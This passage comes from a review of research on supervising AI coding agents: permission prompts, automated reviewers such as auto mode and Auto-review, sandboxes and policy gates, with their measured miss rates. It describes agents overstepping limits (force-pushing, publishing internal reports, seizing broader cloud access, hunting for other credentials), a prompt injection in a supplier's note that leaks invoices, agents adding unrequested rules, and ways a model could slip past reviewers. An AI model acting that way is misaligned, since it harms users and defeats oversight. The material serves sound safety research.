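Habit is a plausible reason for the decline. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ordinary code review, where 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code approved more of it and wrote fewer comments as they gained experience. But Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when the dangerous prompt appeared, so the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

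The results also show that a person would add little to automated review. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. As a second check, testers would therefore have caught about 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, but they caught 15% of the commands it blocked. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people and auto mode tend to miss the same commands.

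The 13.6% may not apply to developers working on their own projects. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and they may not have known which commands were normal for the project. A developer would probably look harder at a command that could delete their company's database. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts, but most of those prompts are harmless, so the approval rate doesn't show whether the 13.6% applies to developers.

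Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to support making auto mode the default. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode stopped in this experiment, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, the gap between 14% and 89% is very large, and other evidence suggests that people are poor at noticing trouble while they work. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed when an attacker had turned their agent against them.

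### Standing rules that still ask

Users could avoid a long series of prompts by making some decisions in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying $12 travel insurance, permanently deleting an old timesheet and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

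One group approved or refused every action. Another set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. For the third group, a model reviewed each action first and either let it through or referred it to the person. It referred 10 actions, including all 7 that were overreach, so the person still decided whether to allow each of those 7. The model couldn't block actions itself, so the experiment doesn't test automated blocking of the kind Anthropic measured.

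People blocked 59.6% of overreach with step-by-step approval, 53.9% with automated review and 39.6% with standing rules. After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan found that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than step-by-step approval and 14.5 points less than automated review. The difference between standing rules and automated review could be due to chance after correcting for multiple comparisons.

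Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which meant a person still had to decide each time. They set 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under standing rules, a person approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically.

This explains why the rules gave little protection, but not why they did worse than asking about everything. The difference arose at the prompts, where people with standing rules approved 66.8% of overreach, compared with 40.3% for people who were asked about every step. A minority of this gap may exist because the most cautious people chose "never" and so left the prompts to more permissive people. Even counting the actions that rules blocked automatically, 60.4% of overreach went ahead under standing rules. Perhaps people who had set rules assumed that anything reaching them had already passed a check, but the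 experiment can't show this.

The way Yan recruited participants doesn't explain the gap either. Nineteen of the 35 people with standing rules joined after random assignment had ended. Without them, the gap between standing rules and step-by-step approval was slightly larger, at 25 points.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since people can welcome an action they didn't request. For example, all 31 people whose rules led to a prompt about calling the airport to confirm a flight approved the call, as did most people in the other groups. But participants also approved actions they had recently objected to. Before the simulated day, they had judged examples of what the assistant might do, and they later approved 24 of the 56 prompts about overreach actions that they themselves had said it should never take.

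Standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. Total time, including setting the rules, fell from 142 to 129 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. The saving might grow over longer use, since people set the rules only once. Participants felt equally in control with all three designs, so a feeling of control is poor evidence that a permission system works.

A "never" rule could have worked better for reading private information. Both actions of this kind were overreach, so the rule would have blocked them without stopping any necessary work. Only 10 of the 35 people chose it, perhaps because they didn't know what the assistant would need later. For other kinds of action, "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions in total. A narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient but requiring approval for new ones, might settle more decisions while blocking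 fewer necessary actions.

### Working out which tools a rule covers

To enforce a rule such as "never delete", the harness also needs information about which tools delete things. In the experiment, Yan assigned each action to its category by hand. For real tools, Yan built software that uses Claude Sonnet 5 to label what each tool can do, based on the tool's name, description and input format.

The full set of labels matched human annotators' labels for 69% of tools, and the main label matched for 90%, in a test on 100 tools that Yan hadn't used to develop the instructions. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so agreement may be higher on ordinary collections of tools.

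In simulations of "never" rules, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to a person reduced the misses only to 11%, because the software was often confident when it was wrong. Its labels for some of the harder tools also changed between runs.

The labels describe what a tool can do in general, not what a particular call will do. For example, a tool that runs any command can list branches or delete them. A working version of standing rules would therefore fail in some ways that Yan's experiment with people did not include.

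### Confident reviews of faulty work

Someone reviewing finished work has more time than someone answering a prompt, but can still check the wrong things. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and had a defect that the tests didn't catch in the other two. The instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic functionality.

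In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero, but running the supplied example again wouldn't.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got:

| Stage reached | Tasks out of 71 |
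|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without following this path. The largest drop came when people checked without a particular risk in mind, such as by asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five tasks, participants had output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

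Participants' confidence did not predict their success. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with their own ratings on other tasks. More skilled Python programmers found more of the defects, but people with more experience using agents did not.

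The researchers also recorded participants' gaze with smart glasses and their heart rate and breathing with a watch. None of these measures reliably predicted whether someone would find the defect, so a harness probably couldn't use them to tell when a user has stopped paying attention. Participants who fixed the defect spent longer on the task (10.8 minutes versus 5.8) and more of that time not typing. They may have spent some of the extra time fixing the defect after they found it.

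People fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second. Their checks were better aimed in the second half, though no more frequent. By then, they had seen their earlier results and had more practice. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had completed made them suspect a trap.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correctly completed task came in between. The second figure comes from six people. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

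### Finding errors in an agent's record

A reviewer can also read the agent's record of its actions, but a full record is tiring to read and a summary can leave out the mistake. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem, each with 12 people. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows its steps alongside screenshots.

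Participants in the initial study used the ordinary record. One task asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

The researchers then tried three kinds of summary. Participants recognized the agent's wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart, 52% with a short text citing evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The summaries covered different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

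For the final study, the researchers built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the supporting evidence. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half with this interface and half with the ordinary record. Those who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the interface and 271 with the ordinary record, though with so few people this difference could be due to chance.

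Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the old one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published figures imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface (4.8 out of 7) than with the old one (3.6).

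One likely reason is that the list relied on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the interface showed a green tick next to that requirement, and a reviewer who trusted the tick would accept the mistake with more confidence.

Watching an agent as it works can help people stop it sooner, but they may not be able to keep up. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs. They avoided the manipulation more often in 14 of 16 tasks, partly because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. Eight participants said they often missed the agent's actions on the screen because they were switching between those and its written plan.

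### Showing what an action will do

People may approve a harmful action because the approval prompt leaves out the facts that would reveal the harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks normal, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know where the file's contents came from.

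The researchers asked 80 volunteers to each make 12 decisions about requests like this, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
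| Those details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. In the invoice example, the last screen showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The person still had to compare this with the original restriction. Adding such information reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. It didn't help when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with or without it.

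The consequence statements in the experiment were always correct. In practice, software would have to produce them by tracking where each file's contents came from. In a separate test, the researchers' tracking software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. Unlike the list of requirements for Magentic-UI, the software recorded what the agent had done and ignored the agent's own account.

Even with the plainest screen, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, far more than the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers refused. Yan's participants blocked about 60% of overreach when they approved every step. The three experiments used different people and tasks, and they also differed in how often something was wrong. Problems appeared in half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, 7 of 18 in Yan's, and a single prompt per session in Anthropic's. Frequent problems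 give people good reason to keep looking for them. Dangerous requests are presumably rare in everyday use, as they were in Anthropic's experiment, so the two higher detection rates probably overstate how well people would do there.

### Choosing when to ask

The timing of a check affects how much work a mistake wastes. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for placing confirmation points within a task. At each point, the user checks whether the work so far is correct. If it isn't, the user looks back through the steps since the last check to find and correct the earliest error, and the agent repeats everything from there.

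One simulated shopping task has eight steps. Each step has an 87.5% chance of success and takes the agent 20 seconds to repeat. The agent completes all eight without an error only about 34% of the time. If it makes a mistake at step 1 and the user checks only at the end, it must spend 160 seconds repeating all eight steps. If the user checks after step 2, it repeats only two steps, which takes 40 seconds. But if the mistake comes at step 8, the earlier checks only add time.

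The model weights these possibilities by their probability. It works backwards from the final step, which always has a check, to find the schedule with the lowest expected time. More checks are worthwhile where errors are likely, redoing work is slow, or checking is quick. In one five-step example, with a check already made after step 1, the best schedule adds checks after steps 2, 3 and 5.

In an experiment with 48 people, checking the agent's work partway through, at points the model chose, cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, compared with checking only at the end. The intermediate checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Most participants (81%) preferred them.

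These savings apply only to mistakes that the agent can fix by repeating a step, not to irreversible ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is, but they didn't test this. They also assume in their model that people recognise an error when they check, but participants in their preliminary study failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

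Most participants (83%) believed that intermediate checks helped prevent harmful errors. The experiment measured time and preferences, so it can't confirm this.

### Better detection or less effort

The designs differ in whether they helped people catch more problems or only made supervision easier.

| Design | Problems caught | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action, original restriction and full log (Hossain and colleagues) | More | Over twice the time per decision |
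| Combined consequence added to those facts (Hossain and colleagues) | Possibly more | Slightly less time than with the log |
| Automated review that refers doubtful actions to a person (Yan) | Similar to step-by-step approval | 10 prompts instead of 18 |
| Standing rules, mostly set to "ask" (Yan) | Fewer | Fewer prompts, no clear saving in time |
| List of requirements and assumptions (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | No change | Possibly faster |
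| Checks during the task instead of only at the end (Zhou and colleagues) | Not measured | 13.5% less time |

Only the fuller approval screens clearly improved detection, and they did so by giving people facts that the ordinary prompt lacked. People using them also took longer over each decision and refused slightly more harmless requests. Spending 30 to 40 seconds on a prompt is reasonable for a few important actions, but few people would do it for every command in a long session.

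This suggests requiring human approval for only a few actions and giving people the facts they need to judge them. Anthropic likewise recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, even with auto mode on. But no experiment has tested whether a more detailed approval screen would still help someone who has just approved 50 harmless commands.

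## Tests of automatic permission checks and fixed limits

Nobody can study every permission prompt in a long session, so developers have looked for checks that don't depend on a person's attention. The two main kinds are automated review and fixed limits, which block certain actions whatever the user or agent intended.

### How auto mode reviews a tool call

In March 2026, Anthropic described how auto mode works in Claude Code. The harness first sorts tool calls by type. Actions that only read, such as opening a file or searching the code, run immediately, and so do actions that match a narrow rule the user has set. The agent can also create and edit files inside the project folder without review, because the user can inspect those changes later through version control. A model reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere.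 Auto mode does not apply very broad rules, such as one that allows every Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.

Suppose a user types "clean up old branches" and the agent issues a command to delete several branches on the shared server. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the harness removes the agent's messages and the output of its tools. Without the agent's messages, it can't talk the reviewer into approving something, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. The harness removes tool output mainly because it can contain hostile instructions.

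Anthropic also tested other combinations. When the reviewer received everything, it did worse on the test for overreach. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some actions that the user had plainly asked for. The chosen design also has a drawback. In the branch example, the reviewer never receives the list of branches that the agent read, so it may not know whose branches they are.

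The review has two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no without reasoning, and is told to block if in doubt. Most actions pass and run at once. If the first stage flags an action, the model reviews the same information again, reasoning step by step. It checks the action against more than twenty rules about what to block, then against a short list of exceptions, then against what the user authorised. Anthropic expects auto mode to block the deletion of the server's branches, because the deletion is hard to undo and the request was vague.

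After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. For example, it might delete only the local branches or ask the user. If blocks accumulate and nobody is there to ask, the harness ends the run.

A user can also set a limit in conversation, such as "don't push until I review", and the reviewer will block actions that violate it. But Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* warns that compaction can remove the message that set the limit. The agent and its reviewer could then both lose the instruction at once.

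### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the acceptable calls, and adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also let through more of the dangerous actions. On 52 real overeager actions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% (about nine actions) after both.

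The sample is so small that the true miss rate for similar actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. It also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so it leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the reviewer treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history stored on the server. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as permission for a later, similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

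Even with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, most blocks can be mistakes. If 10 of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, auto mode would block about eight of those and about 40 acceptable ones. These mistakes are tolerable because the agent usually has to retry only once after each. But because mistakes can make up most of the blocks, the number of blocked actions is a poor measure of how much harm the reviewer has prevented.

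Anthropic considers the 17% a large improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, and arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully. Its later experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that few people review every action that carefully.

### An independent test with ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests with a clear purpose but unclear limits. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests covering four jobs: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a cluster, restarting faulty services and deleting stored files. The researchers varied how explicit each request was, how many targets its wording could match, and whether the targets were high-impact ones, such as live services.

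A fixed policy determined which targets the agent was allowed to act on. For example, a request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" covered only that user's job for that ticket. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked in isolated containers with simulated command-line tools. It attempted 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 were unsafe under the policy. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, a miss rate of 81.0%.

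| Actions | Unsafe actions let through | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 160 that the model reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that skipped review | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

The unreviewed file edits account for 44% of the misses. Each simulated project kept its records, such as the list of stored files, in a file inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the command for deleting a stored file, it often deleted the entry from the list instead, and auto mode doesn't review edits inside the project. This setup is somewhat artificial, because removing a line from a local list wouldn't normally delete anything from a company's cloud storage. But some teams control servers through files in the project, so editing one can change a live system.

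Even excluding these edits, the reviewer did badly. In the branch requests, the agent used only git commands, which auto mode reviews, but 17 of the 22 unsafe deletions went through. These requests closely resemble Anthropic's example of what auto mode would block.

One likely reason is that the reviewer lacked facts it needed. A command that deletes a single branch looks routine unless the reviewer knows the branch belongs to a colleague. The miss rate was 94.4% when the request named one target and 77.6% when its wording matched many, although the mix of jobs explains some of the difference. Ji and colleagues suggest that the reviewer reacts to the size of an operation instead of checking whether the user authorised each target.

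Overall, auto mode barely changed the share of requests the agent completed safely, which was 29.7% with no checks and 32.8% with auto mode.

The researchers ran each request once with one model and used Claude Opus to judge the actions. A person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. Changing the six disputed ones would have moved the miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

### Why the miss rates differ

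The 17% and the 81% measure performance on very different actions. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work, and someone had recognised each time that the agent had gone too far. Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets with similar names next to each other, so an unsafe command often looked exactly like a safe one. They describe their benchmark as a stress test and warn against applying the result to everyday use.

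Neither figure gives a user the miss rate for their own project. That rate will depend partly on how often the agent has to choose between things that look alike but belong to different people. This is rare when an agent works alone on a new program, but it could happen many times while an agent cleans up a shared server.

### Changes to auto mode since the spring

Ji and colleagues tested the version of auto mode available in April 2026. Anthropic says the default reviewing model has since changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Sonnet 5. If a review produces no verdict, the harness now denies the action.

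The reviewer also gets more information than before. Under two changes Anthropic announced in August, it receives the project's git status before a command that could discard unsaved work, and it checks whether a destination is public, private or trusted before the agent sends code there. It also now blocks some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user requests them. These changes should help in the cases they cover, but git status doesn't show whether a colleague needs a branch.

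Anthropic has relaxed at least one rule in auto mode, which used to allow routine pushes only to the project's main branch and to branches the agent was working on or had created. Auto mode now allows routine pushes to any branch of the project, but the reviewer judges a push individually if the branch's name suggests a release or deployment.

None of the improvements in the August announcement concerns ordinary file edits inside the project. Anthropic excludes protected paths from automatic approval, and a user can add a rule that blocks changes to a particular file, but the user has to know in advance that the file controls something important.

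Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, mainly by giving it more information about the project. Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks that Anthropic had never received. On those attacks, the strengthened reviewer caught about half of the ones the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of the ones the earlier version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

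The gains on unseen attacks suggest the reviewer improved in general. But Anthropic cautions that the 7% isn't a miss rate for real use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. An obviously malicious action may also be easier to recognise than a deletion that goes slightly beyond a vague request.

Anthropic also describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to stop processes across about two thousand containers and had queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors during training runs. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full control of the cloud account. These cases show that the reviewer can prevent serious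 harm during real work, but they don't show how often it fails to do so.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes adding automated review to Codex without changing its sandbox or its file and network limits. When an action would go beyond those limits, a second agent decides in the user's place whether to allow it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates automatic review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The agent carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox with no review. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. A person approving every request would have faced 720 prompts instead of three.

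The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's staff had already approved. It failed to deny 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions. Anthropic's reviewer failed to deny 17%, but its test used real overeager actions, and no test has compared the two reviewers on the same ones.

The products also differ in what they review. Auto mode reviews most shell commands wherever they take effect, whereas Auto-review checks an action only if it would leave the sandbox. Codex would have to request approval to delete a branch on a server, because that needs network access, but it could delete the only copy of a file inside the project folder without a review. Auto-review would presumably not check the file edits in AmPermBench either, because they stayed inside the project.

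Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review can't guarantee security and that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless. Hostile text can sometimes defeat automated reviewers of either kind.

### Correct refusals and failed reviews

A low miss rate is useful only if the reviewer also lets legitimate work through. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both by giving reviewers identical actions that were permitted in some cases and forbidden in others. For instance, a refund might be permitted until a manager withdrew the employee's authority to issue it.

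In one test, the small model Qwen3.5-9B reviewed 80 forbidden actions and 80 permitted ones. With one answer format, it stopped all the forbidden actions but let through only 10 of the permitted ones. The model often gave an answer that the software couldn't read, and the software then blocked the action. It blocked 58 of the 80 forbidden actions for this reason. When Jing and colleagues forced the answers into a readable format, the model still stopped all the forbidden actions and let through 71 of the permitted ones.

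Adding a second reviewer can also do more harm than good. On 1,215 requests taken from public examples of access-control systems, the larger Qwen3.5-27B approved only one that it should have refused. A second reviewer corrected that mistake but refused 171 legitimate requests.

Two of the eight reviewers judged all 160 cases in the first set correctly. They had the relevant policy and the evidence of permission in front of them, whereas auto mode's reviewer usually has to infer from a conversation what the user permitted. This suggests that better records of permission could help as much as a better model. But records can't help when the user never decided whether to allow an action, as with the branches on the server.

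### Limits on access

Some limits work without anyone judging intent. For example, a sandbox without network access keeps an agent from deleting branches on a server, but not from deleting files the sandbox lets it change.

Narrow credentials similarly limit an agent to the access its present task needs, which is known as the principle of least privilege. An agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however capable it becomes. Companies usually assign access by role, because nobody could issue an employee new credentials for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that software can issue credentials for each of an agent's tasks, because the tasks arrive as text from which the software can calculate the necessary permissions.

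That protection fails if the agent can find other credentials, as in Anthropic's case of an agent that searched configuration files after a login error. The software also has to work out what the task needs. The request "Clean up old branches" doesn't mention the server, so a program could reasonably issue a credential for deleting branches there or withhold it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that access to a tool is only one of several things to limit. An agent may need a branch tool for one step of a job but not the next, for some branches but not others, or for only part of the data the tool returns. If the agent hands part of the job to another agent, the second agent should receive no more access than its part requires.

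### A rule about tools and arguments

Software can enforce finer limits by checking the arguments of each tool call, which specify what the tool will act on. *Progent* (2025) presents such a system, whose rules allow or forbid a tool under stated conditions. The rules can also specify what happens after the system blocks a call.

Suppose an agent's tool for deleting branches requires a location and a branch name in each call. For the request to clean up old branches, a rule in this style could allow the tool only if the location is "local" and the name doesn't begin with "release/". If the agent tries to delete "old-login" on the server, the software blocks the call because the location isn't "local", and tells the agent to ask the user. If the agent tries to delete the local copy of "old-login", the call runs. The software blocks the deletion of "release/2.1" even if compaction has removed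 the user's instruction to leave the release branches alone.

This rule protects the server only if the agent has no other way to delete branches. An agent that can run any shell command could use git directly, so the policy has to restrict the shell as well. The same kind of gap appeared in AmPermBench, where the agent reached its goal by editing files with a tool that nobody was checking.

Claude Code offers a simpler version, in which a user can require an approval prompt for any command that begins with "git push". This rule applies before the automated review, so the reviewer can't approve the command instead. Deleting a branch on a server normally uses "git push", while deleting a local branch doesn't. The rule can therefore distinguish the two without judging what the user meant, as long as the agent writes the command in the usual form.

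*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete policies by hand, which is error-prone. Progent can also have a model draft the policies from the user's request and update them as the agent works. This saves effort, but the model has to guess the user's intent.

### From what users want to what software enforces

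*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let individual users set permissions. It compares how the systems collect a user's wishes, convert them into a policy, and enforce that policy while the agent runs.

Users may describe what they want in ordinary language, choose from fixed options such as "always" and "never", or write structured rules. Some systems apply these choices exactly as given. Others use a model to translate the user's words into rules, or to predict the rules from the request without asking the user. To enforce the rules, a system can use ordinary software or another model, or ask the user.

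Twelve of the systems enforce their policies deterministically, meaning the same action under the same policy always gets the same decision. Three of them enforce policies by asking the user. But deterministic enforcement can't correct an earlier mistake. If a model wrongly infers that the user wants the server's branches deleted, the software will allow the deletion every time.

Michael and Roesner checked whether each system required little work from the user, had policies with a precise formal basis, and enforced them deterministically. No system fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, which is a problem for users who realize partway through a job that their first choice was wrong.

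The researchers also tried five commercial products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. These mostly offered either frequent prompts or an automated reviewer that users could barely inspect or control. In the Claude chatbot, the researchers selected "Needs approval" for a tool, but the agent still created an email draft without asking. In ChatGPT's agent mode, users couldn't set permissions for the remote browser. In Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, users couldn't withdraw access to a folder within a session once they had granted it. The researchers couldn't examine the products' internal rules, and these details may have changed since.

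### Written instructions and an enforced gate

Many teams write an agent's limits in a file that it reads when it starts work. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared a 278-word file of this kind with a gate, a filter that used fixed rules and no model to block forbidden requests to a simulated service. Dhuri turned off the agents' permission prompts and gave three of the agents chances to cross a boundary, for example by using a powerful credential left in the project.

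With the gate in place, agents attempted forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps, three without the rules file and two with it. OpenCode running a DeepSeek model made all five attempts, and the gate blocked them all. Without the gate, and with a neutral file of the same length in place of the rules, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs.

This shows that the gate worked, but not whether the written rules did. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, the gate was active at three of the four boundaries in every run, with or without the rules file. Five attempts are also too few to show whether the file made a difference. The inbox experiment on compaction is better evidence that agents can break a written ban, because some deletions happened even when the latest message repeated the ban.

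The file did have an effect Dhuri hadn't planned. Its rules required agents to do exactly what the task asked, but also to add a safeguard against processing the same request twice, which the tasks hadn't asked for. Three of the four agents passed almost as many of Dhuri's hidden tests with the file as without it. Codex added the safeguard, and its pass rate fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Each combination ran only once, so Codex might not always make the same choice.

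### What strict limits cost

Blocking more actions also makes some legitimate work harder or impossible. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Permission Denied* with 12 coding agents and 89 command-line tasks. Each agent attempted every task three times at each of three levels of restriction.

At the open level, the agent had full control of the machine and unrestricted network access. At the middle level, it ran as an ordinary user. The strict level also limited it to a fixed list of 205 internet domains and let it write only to a few folders. The agents received no warning about these limits and discovered them through error messages.

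Every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more to run at the strict level than at the open one. The drop in success rate ranged from 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5 to 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5. The increase in cost ranged from 16% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 167% for Grok 4.5.

The strict limits made seven of the tasks impossible for any agent. On the other 82, the average results were:

| Outcome | Open | Ordinary user | Strict |
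|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

About three quarters of the loss on these tasks came from removing full control of the machine. The network and file restrictions and tighter privilege limits together added only 1.8 points to the loss. This split may partly reflect the benchmark, which was built for agents that could change anything in their container.

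Agents rarely gave up when they met a limit. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 restricted runs of one agent on two tasks and attributed 97% of the change in cost to workarounds, such as building software from source when the agent couldn't download it. Workarounds like this are legitimate, but the user probably didn't expect them. A limit can therefore reduce the damage an agent could do but make its next steps harder to predict.

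The researchers measured only the limits' downsides, not how much harm they prevented. The strict level still let agents read files across the machine, so it wouldn't have stopped them from reading secrets stored there. The agents might have wasted less effort if someone had told them about the limits, but the experiment didn't test this.

The drop in success rate was fairly easy to foresee from whether the benchmark's own example solution still worked at the strict level. For the 50 tasks where it did, the agents' success rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. For the 32 tasks that needed a different solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Users can similarly check whether their normal way of doing a job would work within the limits. For example, someone who wants only local branches deleted can block deletions on the server without making the job any harder.

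## Usage records: how much freedom people give agents in practice

Automated review and fixed limits protect users only while turned on, and most users can loosen or skip them. Agent products record these choices automatically, so developers can study people doing real work, in far greater numbers than in any experiment. But the records rarely show whether a user was paying attention, or whether the agent did something harmful that nobody noticed.

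### How long agents work without a person

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long turns last in Claude Code. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn length stayed near 45 seconds for several months, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January.

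The growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that people were gradually giving the agent more freedom, and that models could already handle more than they were given.

A long turn doesn't always mean much independent work, though. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses Claude Code records from an analytics company's clients, describes one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated process to finish, and another that just checked on something every ten minutes.

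### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic also compared users by how many sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 turned off approval prompts entirely in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often too, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

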